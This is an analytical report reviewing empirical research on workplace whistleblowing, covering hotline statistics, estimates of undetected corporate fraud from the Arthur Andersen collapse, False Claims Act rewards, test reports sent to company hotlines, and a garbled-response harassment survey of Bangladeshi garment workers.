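A much smaller study in medicine shows more directly how good leadership can raise the number of errors detected. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) examined eight hospital units. Trained medical investigators measured medication errors, while Edmondson assessed how the teams worked. The investigators found more errors in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected.

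Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes some of the managers as authoritarian and punitive, and quotes a nurse who was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after a mistake. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs instead of suits and talked to staff about their own mistakes. Edmondson called the atmosphere in these units "psychological safety", meaning that people could admit an error without expecting humiliation.

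She concluded that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors staff make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought that where errors have serious consequences, willingness may matter more. The example of Firm A and Firm B has the same ambiguity, but here outside investigators counted the errors, and even they seem to have depended partly on what nurses would reveal.

With only eight units, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a few unusual wards could produce one that large. The better-led units might also have treated sicker patients, who need more drugs and so give staff more opportunities for error. Edmondson's explanation is plausible because it fits the differences in how managers treated mistakes, but a real difference in safety could have produced the same error counts.

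Edmondson's finding also shows a weakness in company-wide figures. She described the effect as local to groups of about four to 20 people, with differences between wards of the same hospital. This may be one reason why Howell and colleagues found only weak links when they compared whole hospital trusts. A company with 157 reports a year could have nine divisions where people speak up and one where nobody dares to, and its overall rate would still look normal. A board would learn more from the rate in each division, provided the divisions are large enough for the differences to be meaningful.

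The same openness is less likely to expose fraud, since a manager who is taking bribes has no reason to welcome reports about them, however friendly he is otherwise.

### Second-hand reports

Stubben and Welch later used the NAVEX records to study second-hand reports, which come from people who heard about a problem from someone else. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), they say that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate these than first-hand reports. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) reports a larger gap of nearly two to one. Companies with more second-hand reports also had fewer lawsuits and fines.

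Stubben and Welch offer two explanations. People with direct knowledge of wrongdoing may have taken part in it and fear punishment, so a colleague may be the only person willing to report it. Trivial complaints also tend to be first-hand. An employee might report that somebody moved his stapler, but a colleague would rarely report that for him.

A follow-up study, *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024), combined the hotline data with a series of experiments on managers. The managers considered first-hand reports less credible because they suspected the reporter of acting out of self-interest. They assumed that people would pass on someone else's concern only if it was legitimate. The higher substantiation rate for secondhand reports may therefore partly reflect managers' beliefs about reporters, and investigators may stop looking sooner when they suspect a selfish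 motive.

Welch and Penman report that calling the channel a "help line" increases the number of reports and lowers the substantiation rate. A company can still confirm more problems at the lower rate. If it went from 100 reports with 44% substantiated to 150 with 34%, it would confirm 51 problems instead of 44, but would have to investigate 50 more reports. A company can therefore change both of its main hotline statistics by renaming the channel, even if conduct stays the same.

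All these papers use the same vendor's records and come from an overlapping group of researchers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if another team had found the same results in another vendor's records.

### The newest benchmark

NAVEX's published figures for 2022 through 2025 are the vendor's summary of its clients' records, not a sample of all employers.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
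|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reports per 100 employees | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Median share of reports made anonymously | 56% | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| Median substantiation rate | 41% | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| Retaliation complaints as a share of all reports | 0.96% | 1.12% | 1.13% | 1.20% |
| Substantiation rate for retaliation complaints | 17% | 16% | 18% | 16% |

Report volume is at a record high, but it varies greatly by type of employer and by country. Government bodies had the highest median in 2025 and listed companies the lowest. For 2024, NAVEX (2025) gives medians of 1.78 for the United States and 0.67 for Europe. Employment law and the habit of using hotlines also differ between the two, so the gap may not reflect differences in misconduct alone.

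Organisations with the fewest reports per employee receive a much larger share of reports about accounting than other organisations do, and a much smaller share about workplace conduct. Their staff may think the hotline is only for financial fraud. Much of the volume on a busy hotline may therefore come from personnel complaints. At the average rate for 2016, the company with 10,000 employees would have received about 86 personnel reports a year and only one about accounting. If its hotline helped to prevent accounting lawsuits, it would have done so largely through that one report, or through a general willingness to speak up that the other reports reflect.

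At the median organisation in NAVEX's records, more than half of reports are anonymous. Safecall (2026), a British vendor, reports 56% for its own cases. NAVEX's figure has fallen from 65% in 2009, which could mean that staff have become less afraid, or that companies now log more conversations in which the reporter's identity is obvious. 71% of web reports are anonymous, compared with only 3% of reports made by routes other than the web form and the telephone.

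Anonymity seems to make a report less likely to be substantiated. The median substantiation rate in 2025 was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones. Investigators can't easily question someone they can't identify, and only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. The two groups also report different things, so the gap isn't a clean measure of anonymity's effect. If it were, the purchasing clerk's chance of success would fall from 30% to about 20% when she left out her name. Even with her risk of retaliation halved, reporting would stop being worthwhile for her at almost exactly that point.

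Substantiation rates can also change too quickly to be a reliable guide to how many reports are true. The rate for accounting reports rose from 48% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, then fell to 46% in 2025. Accounting whistleblowers' honesty is unlikely to have changed that much in two years. The swings are more likely due to changes in how companies classify and investigate cases, or in which companies are in the sample.

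About 28,000 of the 2025 reports were mainly complaints of retaliation. The rise in their share since 2022 could mean more retaliation or more willingness to report it. Their low substantiation rate may partly reflect managers' distrust of self-interested reporters, which Stubben, Burris and colleagues found in their experiments. That distrust could extend to people who complain of retaliation, who are usually describing what happened to them and have a job or a promotion at stake. The hotline records don't show how much of the low rate comes from this distrust and how much from the difficulty of proving why a manager acted.

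## Fraud records and natural experiments on retaliation costs and rewards

Fraud records cover cases that came to light, so researchers can study who exposed them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined large US companies accused of fraud between 1996 and 2004. It found that investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose role is to catch fraud, exposed relatively little of it. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%, according to figures from the study quoted in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021).

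Employees were the largest single source of fraud detection, but they had little to gain. Dyck and colleagues examined the treatment of 17 employee whistleblowers and found that 14 lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Business Ethics' *Who detects corporate fraud* (2010) quotes their conclusion that only two groups had strong incentives to come forward: journalists covering large cases, and employees who could claim a share of the money recovered from a fraud against the government.

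*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, is newer and broader. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times the share found by internal auditors. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. These were frauds against an employer, such as theft or fake invoices, whereas Dyck and colleagues studied companies that misled their investors. The employees' share may be higher in the ACFE survey because reporting a colleague's theft serves the company's interests.

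### Why detected cases mislead

In ACFE's survey, organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without one. Their frauds also lasted 12 months instead of 17. A hotline could produce this gap by ending frauds sooner, but also by revealing small frauds that other organisations never find.

Suppose two employers each suffer three frauds, costing $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. The employer with a hotline discovers all three, so its median loss is $100,000. The employer without one discovers only the two larger frauds, so its median loss is $150,000. This gap matches the survey's, even though the frauds cost both employers the same.

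Organisations with hotlines also differ from the rest in size. About 85% of organisations with 100 or more employees had a hotline, compared with 24% of smaller ones. All 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with lower median losses. Losses were 50% lower with a code of conduct and 33% lower with a hotline, but it seems unlikely that a document halves losses by itself. More likely, well-run organisations have both smaller losses and more of these measures.

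The survey also claims that fraud training makes employees more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposes a fraud. The evidence is that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so trained staff would have sent about two-thirds of the tips even if training had no effect. Allowing for this reduces the ratio from 2.4 to about 1.2.

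ACFE's case selection adds a further bias. ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Small, unsolved and abandoned cases are therefore missing or rare.

Records of detected frauds cannot show how many went undetected. If 100 frauds were detected, 43 of them through tips, the true total could be 110 or 1,000. The share found by tips doesn't measure how willing people are to report, either. If fear reduced successful tips from 43 to 40 while cuts to audit departments reduced other discoveries from 57 to 40, the share would rise from 43% to 50%. ACFE's often-quoted estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud doesn't establish how much goes undetected, because it is the opinion of the examiners surveyed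 and not a calculation from their cases.

### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen revealed

To estimate the share of fraud that goes undetected, researchers need a group of companies where nearly all fraud comes out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses a group that approximates this, the former clients of Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals.

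The method starts from a simple relationship:

frauds that come to light = frauds committed × chance of detection

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, its clients could not have behaved better in anticipation of the extra scrutiny. The estimate depends on fraud having been equally common in both groups and on all of the fraud at the former Andersen clients having come out. If both conditions hold, the chance of detection in normal conditions is the rate of exposed fraud at the other companies divided by the rate at the former Andersen clients.

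The calculation is easiest to follow for restatements, in which a company corrects its published accounts. The published results imply that, of 168 restatements not due to clerical errors, 51 were at former Andersen clients (14.4% of those clients) and 117 were at other companies (4.9% of those companies). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so by this measure about a third of misreporting comes to light in normal conditions and two-thirds stays hidden.

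Dyck and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other measures:

| Measure | Cases | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The estimate combines the first two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not other kinds of deception. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that its revenue depended on price-fixing, which an auditor could easily have missed.

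In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. If 33% of securities fraud is detected, the rate found in accounting cases, then about 10% of large companies were committing it, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%. Using the 47% detection rate from the securities lawsuits themselves would give 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the 10% figure because they think the lawsuits miss more of what was hidden at former Andersen clients.

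If some fraud at those clients stayed hidden, the true undetected share is larger than two-thirds, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. But the estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients were more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If fraud had been 1.5 times as common among them, the same data would mean that half of all fraud goes undetected instead of two-thirds.

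Some evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies. On eight measures of misconduct or suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000, they were never significantly worse, and on some they looked better. In 2004–2006, once the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had statistically similar rates of exposed fraud. The evidence from securities lawsuits is less reassuring, with a ratio of 0.63. Chance could easily produce that figure with only 53 cases, but so could a real difference between the groups.

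The result for restatements is fairly stable, staying between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever single industry or region Dyck and colleagues left out. The result for fraud exposed by auditors is much less stable. It depends on 21 cases, and the published ratio implies that only seven of them were at former Andersen clients. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises the estimated detection rate from 29% to 59%. New auditors may also have insisted on corrections out of caution, so some restatements may reflect a stricter reading of the rules rather than hidden fraud. All of the "frauds" are allegations or corrections, because companies almost always settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

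Even so, this is the best available estimate of hidden misconduct at large companies. If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, then employees publicly expose only about 6% of all frauds. That figure is rough because the two studies define fraud differently, and it leaves out any fraud that a company stopped quietly after an internal report.

### Making dismissal less costly

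The Andersen study estimates how much misconduct stays hidden but doesn't explain why. Fear of dismissal is an obvious possible reason, and researchers can test it by finding a change that makes losing a job less harmful. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits for this test.

In the reporting rule, higher benefits reduce C, the harm that retaliation would do. The purchasing clerk kept quiet because her expected harm of 60 exceeded the 40 that reporting was worth to her. If higher benefits lowered C from 150 to 90, her expected harm would fall to 36 and she would report, even with the same misconduct and the same chance of retaliation.

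Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator when benefits rose. Violations and penalties also rose, which trivial complaints alone would not have caused. This suggests that hazards already existed and that workers had known about them but kept quiet.

Another possible explanation is that workplaces became more dangerous at the same time. Governments sometimes raise benefits when jobs are scarce, and struggling employers may then spend less on safety. But the effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. Fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than a general decline in safety does, although badly managed companies might also be the first to cut safety spending.

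The finding may not apply fully to other misconduct. A missing machine guard is easy to see, and an inspector can confirm it in minutes, while proving fraud may take years. Unemployment benefits also replace only a small part of a high salary, so a similar increase would do little for a well-paid engineer or executive. The benefits don't help someone whom a whole industry refuses to hire, either.

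Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that the regulator will investigate. A better safety net would not solve either problem.

### Paying people to come forward

Governments can also encourage reporting by paying for it. Under the False Claims Act, a US law from 1863, a private person who knows of fraud against the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The complaint stays secret while the Department of Justice investigates, typically for about two years. The department then either joins the case or leaves the whistleblower to continue alone. A successful whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money recovered if the department joins and 25–30% if it does not.

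Whistleblowers' rewards can be large because a company that loses owes three times the government's damages, plus penalties. If a contractor overcharged by $1 million, it would owe $3 million before penalties, and a whistleblower's 20% share of that would be $600,000.

Dey and colleagues wanted to know whether larger rewards bring out more cases. They used three appeals court rulings, each of which raised the likely payout in one part of the country:

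- In 1994, one court ruled that the department could influence a settlement between a whistleblower and a company only if it had joined the case.
- In 2002, a second court ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007, a third court allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

Whistleblowers had no control over when these rulings came or which states they covered. Dey and colleagues could therefore compare the change in lawsuits in the affected districts with the change elsewhere over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. If lawsuits rose by 10% where rewards had increased and by 3% elsewhere, they would attribute the extra seven percentage points to the rewards.

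The data cover 5,138 lawsuits filed from 1994 to 2012. In the main estimate, larger rewards increased the number of lawsuits by 6.9%. The average district received fewer than three a year, so the increase is roughly one extra lawsuit per district every four or five years. The estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method, which compares each ruling separately with districts that none of the three rulings affected, gives a larger and clearer increase of about 11%.

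Dey and colleagues found that after rewards rose, the department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. This is decent evidence against critics' expectation that rewards would attract a flood of baseless claims. Most claims under the Act still do not succeed. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits with available court records ended in a settlement.

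The rise in cases that the department joined is harder to interpret. After the 1994 ruling, the department could supervise a settlement only by joining the case, so it had a reason to join more cases even if the claims were no better than before. To test whether a general change in the department's behaviour explained their results, Dey and colleagues looked at lawsuits that it had brought without a whistleblower. The effects there were significantly smaller, which suggests that whistleblowers' own decisions matter. Still, the whole study depends on three rulings in a country with only 12 of these appeals regions.

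In an earlier draft of the 2010 study, Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. They favoured extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. Congress did something similar in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions that the SEC collects.

A share of the recovery rewards a whistleblower only when the misconduct they report leads to a payment. More than half of the lawsuits in Dey and colleagues' data concerned health programmes, where each false bill is for a specific amount. An employee who knows that a company has ignored a serious danger may have nothing to claim a share of until somebody suffers harm, and perhaps not even then.

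### What whistleblowers earned afterwards

How large a reward needs to be depends on what whistleblowers lose by reporting. Dey and colleagues used public records to compare 86 of the whistleblowers with 86 coworkers of similar age and position at the same companies. After the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' estimated income was 7.3–8.6% lower than if it had followed their coworkers'. The larger figure is about $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there after ten years. The whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments or claims on their property for unpaid debts, especially in the first year. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, divorce or acquire a criminal record.

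Dey and colleagues could not see anyone's pay, so they estimated these income figures from the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This method misses a large pay cut if the person stays in the same house, and it counts a move to a cheaper area for family reasons as a loss of income.

Professional networking profiles also suggest that whistleblowers suffered setbacks but mostly overcame them. Dey and colleagues found profiles for 89 whistleblowers from listed companies, who spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. The next job was at least as good as the old one in 52% of cases and worse in 10%, while 21% became self-employed. People whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep such a profile, so actual outcomes could be worse. Senior managers seemed to do badly, but there were only six of them.

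Dey and colleagues compare these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000, which is the 18.5% chance of a settlement multiplied by the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's 20% share. Losing $6,500 a year for ten years comes to $65,000, and 1.1 years without the average salary of about $50,600 brings the total loss to roughly $120,000. On average, then, the reward exceeds the financial losses by about $20,000.

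Few whistleblowers receive close to the average, however. On these figures, more than four in five get nothing, and the rest get about $760,000 each. Successful whistleblowers also wait an average of four years for the money. A cautious employee with a mortgage might refuse this gamble even if it paid off on average, so the people who sue may be unusually willing to take risks or care about more than the money. The calculation also leaves out depression, anxiety and other harm that does not appear in public records.

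### Whether reporting deters fraud

Rewards may do more good by deterring fraud than by exposing it. A finance director has a reason not to falsify the accounts if he knows that any employee could earn a large sum by reporting him. Dey and colleagues did not study deterrence, but they cite evidence of it from accounting research.

Wilde (2017) found that companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively after an employee made an allegation against them. Berger and Lee (2022) concluded that the Dodd-Frank rewards deterred accounting fraud. Both results fit the theory that misconduct falls when reporting becomes more likely.

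Deterrence is still hard to establish, because nobody can count frauds that did not happen. A company that has just faced an allegation may behave better because lawyers and auditors are watching it, rather than because it fears another report. It may also learn to hide misconduct more carefully, which would look the same in any measure based on detected fraud. Congress passed Dodd-Frank after a financial crisis, together with many other new rules, so a fall in fraud after 2010 would not by itself show that the rewards had caused it.

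If rewards deter fraud, report counts become even harder to interpret, because a successful programme makes people more willing to report each fraud but leaves fewer frauds to report. Suppose witnesses see 50 frauds and report 20% of them before a programme starts, then see 25 and report 40% afterwards. There are 10 reports in both periods, but the number of frauds they leave unreported falls from 40 to 15.

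### Stock options and silence

Companies can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent, sometimes without meaning to. Many pay staff partly in stock options, the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If a report exposes fraud and the share price falls, the employee who made the report loses money too.

Exposure of a fraud costs a company about 25% of its market value, according to an earlier estimate that Dyck and colleagues use in their study of Arthur Andersen's clients. Suppose an engineer has options to buy 10,000 shares at $80 each when the market price is $100. She could make $200,000 by using them today. If the price falls by 25% to $75, the options are worth nothing unless the price recovers. Her colleagues' options lose value too, which gives them a reason to resent her and to discourage her from speaking. In the reporting rule, this loss reduces B, the value to her of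 stopping the wrongdoing, because she suffers it when her report succeeds.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that the misreporting companies that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

This is a correlation, and the options may not have caused the silence. Fast-growing companies often pay in options because they are short of cash, and they are also under pressure to report good results. Their staff may be newer and less able to recognise false accounts, so few might have blown the whistle even if they had been paid entirely in cash. Unlike the studies of rewards and retaliation costs, this one has no court ruling or change in benefits that would separate the effect of the options from these other differences.

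Owning shares can also encourage employees to speak up. An employee who expects to hold shares for years loses more if a small fraud grows into a large one, and so may want managers to stop it early. This gives the employee a reason to report internally rather than externally, since an internal report might fix the problem without a public scandal. The balance between these motives matters at AI companies, where equity can be a large part of an employee's wealth.

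### Do outside rewards drain internal channels?

Employers often object that rewards will tempt staff to go directly to the government, and that the company will then lose the chance to correct a problem it understands better than any regulator. Stubben and Welch found that accounting's share of hotline reports fell after 2010, which fits this objection but has other explanations.

The False Claims Act provides a good test because it pays people whether or not they tell their employer first. Dey and colleagues read the court records of lawsuits by about 1,650 employees and found that 897, or a little over half, had reported the problem internally before suing. They counted only people who clearly described an internal report, so the true share may be higher. They also cite Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), a smaller study of fraud lawsuits against drug companies, which found that nearly all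 the insiders had first tried to resolve the matter within the company. Few had set out to sue, and the company's response often changed their minds.

The share of lawsuits that followed an internal report did not fall when the three court rulings increased rewards. The estimate was a slight rise, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. The average on this measure was only 16.5%, apparently because districts with no usable court records in a given year counted as zero. A fall of 1.5 points from that average would be a drop of about a tenth. The study can't exclude a drop of that size, but it does rule out a mass departure from internal channels.

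That evidence comes from rulings that made an existing reward larger, so it doesn't show what happens when a government introduces rewards for the first time. The court records also omit everyone who reported internally and never sued. And because the records don't show whether a company had enough time to respond, someone would be counted as having reported internally even if a larger reward led them to hurry to court after a token conversation with a supervisor.

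About 30% of lawsuits from people who went straight to the authorities ended in a settlement, compared with 25% from people who had reported internally first. The average settlement was similar, so the cases that bypassed the employer were no weaker. Almost 90% of the people who went straight to the authorities gave no reason for doing so. Among the rest, the most common reason was fear of retaliation.

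By the whistleblowers' accounts, 60% of the companies that received an internal report ignored it, 10% tried to cover up the problem and 6% opened an internal investigation. The company dismissed the whistleblower in 37% of cases and did not retaliate in about 20%. These figures don't show how companies treat internal reports in general, because an employee whose company investigates and fixes the problem has little reason to sue, and one who does sue has a reason to describe the company's conduct as unfavorably as possible. But they do suggest that many of the cases that reach the government are ones the company had a chance to resolve internally.

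Most of these warnings came through informal channels. Among whistleblowers who reported internally, 38% told their direct supervisor and 34% told top management, while only 2–4% used a hotline. Dey and colleagues suggest that some companies had no hotline, that some hotlines did not work, and that reports to working hotlines may have led to solutions without a lawsuit. A board that looked only at hotline reports would have missed nearly all of the internal warnings that preceded these lawsuits.

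## Controlled experiments on protection, anonymity and hotline quality

Few of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied had used a hotline, and the researchers suspected this was partly because some hotlines did not work. Researchers can test whether hotlines work by sending them reports and recording the replies. Experiments can also test what makes people report. By randomly assigning protection, anonymity or rewards, researchers can separate the effect of each from other influences without waiting for a court ruling or a change in benefits. Few such experiments have taken place inside real organisations, and most of the rest involve small sums of money or only ask people what they would do.

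### Test reports to company hotlines

Soltes tested the telephone lines and web pages for reporting misconduct at 250 companies, chosen at random from 685 large and mid-sized listed companies in the United States. He published the study in 2020 as *Paper Versus Practice*, and the figures here come from his 2018 draft. He found at least one of 12 kinds of obstacle at 20% of the companies. Some web links led to the company's home page, and some telephone lines were dead. One company's "anonymous" address accepted emails only from identifiable company accounts. At another, the employee who answered said the caller had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an "anonymous" report.

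The true share is probably higher. Nineteen companies could not be tested because some firms put their hotline details behind a staff login. Large companies are also more likely than small ones to have a compliance department that maintains the hotline. Neglect seems a more likely cause of the obstacles than sabotage, because companies with stronger predicted financial controls had more of them.

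Soltes also sent four invented inquiries to the companies over two months, in random order:

- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and may later vote on the company's planning applications.
- A supervisor asks staff to hold back invoices.
- A photograph shows a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives client work to staff who drink with the client, and the person writing does not drink for religious reasons.

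More than 90% of companies replied in good time. They closed or left unanswered 7.5% of the inquiries about invoices and just over 11% of those about the rally and the drinking. This is evidence against the common complaint that companies set up hotlines for show and ignore the reports they receive.

But the replies varied in quality. Forty-six companies answered the car park question without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. One company called delaying invoices a form of financial fraud, while another considered it ordinary cash management. Two companies told the person asking to take the matter to human resources. Replies signed by a named person had an 18% chance of treating the invoices as serious, compared with 4% for other replies.

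The inquiries were also easier to handle than many real reports. Harvard's lawyers worried about misleading companies, so Soltes phrased the inquiries as requests for guidance and did not answer follow-up questions. A compliance officer can answer a question about a car park in a few minutes, but an accusation against the finance director requires an investigation. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that nobody had adequately investigated fraud reports there before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost more than $100,000 and might have cost only $7,000 if someone had followed up on the first call.

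This helps reconcile the high reply rate with the accounts of whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act, 60% of whom said their company had ignored them. A company can reply to a report and still do nothing about it. The lawsuits also come disproportionately from companies where internal reporting failed.

### What direct questions miss

Boudreau and colleagues tested whether people would report more if nobody could prove what they had said. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer, outside working hours, and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. A random half answered directly, and the rest answered under hard garbling, in which the system records some "no" answers as "yes". The analysis covers 2,143 of the workers and excludes the others mainly because one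 interviewer had not followed the procedure.

The table compares all the workers who answered directly with all those who answered under garbling, after removing the false "yes" answers.

| | Direct questions | Hard garbling | Share missed by direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 36% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% | 67% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% | 64% |

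A confidential survey with direct questions would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to disclose under garbling. Even the garbling estimates are probably too low, because some victims will have said "no" under either method.

Boudreau and colleagues put the increases at 45% for threats, 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment. The two largest percentages compare garbling with the plainest version of the survey, in which the published rates imply that only six of about 390 workers reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment. With so few reports, the percentage-point increases are a better guide. They were 4.4 points for physical harassment and 4.8 for sexual harassment, each with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 7 points.

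The company's own channels missed more harassment than the direct survey did. Among workers who disclosed harassment when asked directly, 43% of those threatened, 52% of those physically harassed and 68% of those sexually harassed said they had already reported it internally. That would mean the company had heard about threats from 3.7% of its workers, physical harassment from 1.0% and sexual harassment from 1.9%. Workers who disclose harassment only under garbling are unlikely to have complained to management. If none of them had, the channels picked up about 27% of the threats, 17% of the physical harassment and 24% of the sexual harassment that garbling revealed.

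An earlier survey of garment workers in their communities, which Boudreau and colleagues reanalysed, also suggests that workers underreport harassment. In it, 20% of workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. For sexual harassment, the figures were 11% and zero. Several people can witness one incident, so the gap doesn't measure underreporting exactly, but the zero is hard to explain unless some victims stayed silent.

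Workers might have said "yes" more often under garbling because the procedure confused them, or because the interviewers' explanation included a general assurance of safety. About 9% of them got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all the harassment answers from these workers as "no", garbling still raised reporting by 3.6 to 3.8 points. The interviewers also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbling group were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests they understood which answers the system protected. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the matter, and propose a further trial that keeps the same assurances but records only one answer in 100 as an automatic "yes".

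The garbled answers also bear on how much corroboration an employer should require before acting. About 40% of the 112 production teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. An employer that waited for two accusers would miss most cases. Pei and Strulovici gave a similar warning on theoretical grounds, although their concern was that offenders would adapt to such a rule. The victims may be less isolated than these figures suggest, because the estimates use an average of only seven workers from teams of 15 or more, and a second victim may have been among the colleagues left out.

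### Anonymity for the reporter and doubt in the recipient

For some of the Bangladeshi workers, the interviewers left out questions about their production team and supervisor, which made a leaked answer harder to trace. This had no detectable effect on reports of threats or sexual harassment. Reports of physical harassment rose by nearly 3 points, but that could easily be due to chance. Deniability therefore had a clearer effect than removing details. However, the interviewers called numbers that the company had supplied, so workers had reason to think somebody could identify them anyway. The result may not apply to a web form that never asks for a name.

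Anonymity may encourage people to report misconduct but make their reports less effective. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced members of company audit committees judged the credibility of an allegation that executives had misreported the company's finances, and decided how much to spend investigating it. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they considered anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to commit resources to them. The journal also mentions similar findings from 84 chief audit executives and their deputies.

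The committee members were judging an invented allegation, so their doubts suggest that recipients' skepticism is part of the reason anonymous reports are substantiated less often in NAVEX's records. The Journal of Accountancy recommends that internal auditors follow the same standard steps for anonymous and named reports, which would at least stop them from dismissing anonymous ones on instinct.

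Soltes found that 33 companies, or 13% of his sample, discouraged anonymity in their codes of conduct. One warned that it might find an anonymous report "difficult or impossible" to investigate. Such companies were more likely to have weak predicted controls. The estimated chance of discouraging anonymity was 10% for a company with one recent regulatory violation and 17% for a company with three. A company with many problems may want names so it can investigate faster, but managers who would rather not hear about the problems would choose the same wording.

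Outside firms ran more than 90% of the telephone hotlines in Soltes's sample, and two vendors, NAVEX and Convercent, ran more than 90% of the web pages. Earlier psychological research had advised companies to keep hotlines in-house, but one lawyer for whistleblowers thought an outside operator seemed impartial, like someone taking a car insurance claim. Soltes could not say which view was right because the sample included so few in-house hotlines. None of the experiments described here compared a channel run by people with one run by an AI system, so they can't show whether staff would confide more readily in software or how recipients would view the resulting reports.

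### Protection that backfires

In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, participants playing employees made more true reports and more false ones when protection was easy to obtain. Prosecutors then responded less strongly to reports, which weakened the deterrent effect on employers. Protecting employees only when their reports proved correct reduced these problems, though investigations in the game always uncovered the truth.

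The game also made lying attractive, because employees who invented a report did not have to face colleagues afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that people will exploit protection when they benefit from doing so, and that those who receive reports will notice. It can't show how many employees of a real company would lie.

An employer's description of its protections can also discourage reports by making readers think about retaliation. Wainberg and Perreault (2016) studied hotline policies for audit firms and found that people were less willing to report when the policy vividly described the retaliation that the firm prohibited, as Hellegaard (2016) explains in *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear*.

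In the reporting rule, the description raises the employee's estimate of the risk of retaliation, even though the actual risk is unchanged or lower. An anonymous web form had reduced the purchasing clerk's estimate to 20%, and she would report as long as it stayed below about 27%. If the page above the form warned her about demotion, threats and harassment, a rise of about seven percentage points would be enough to stop her from reporting.

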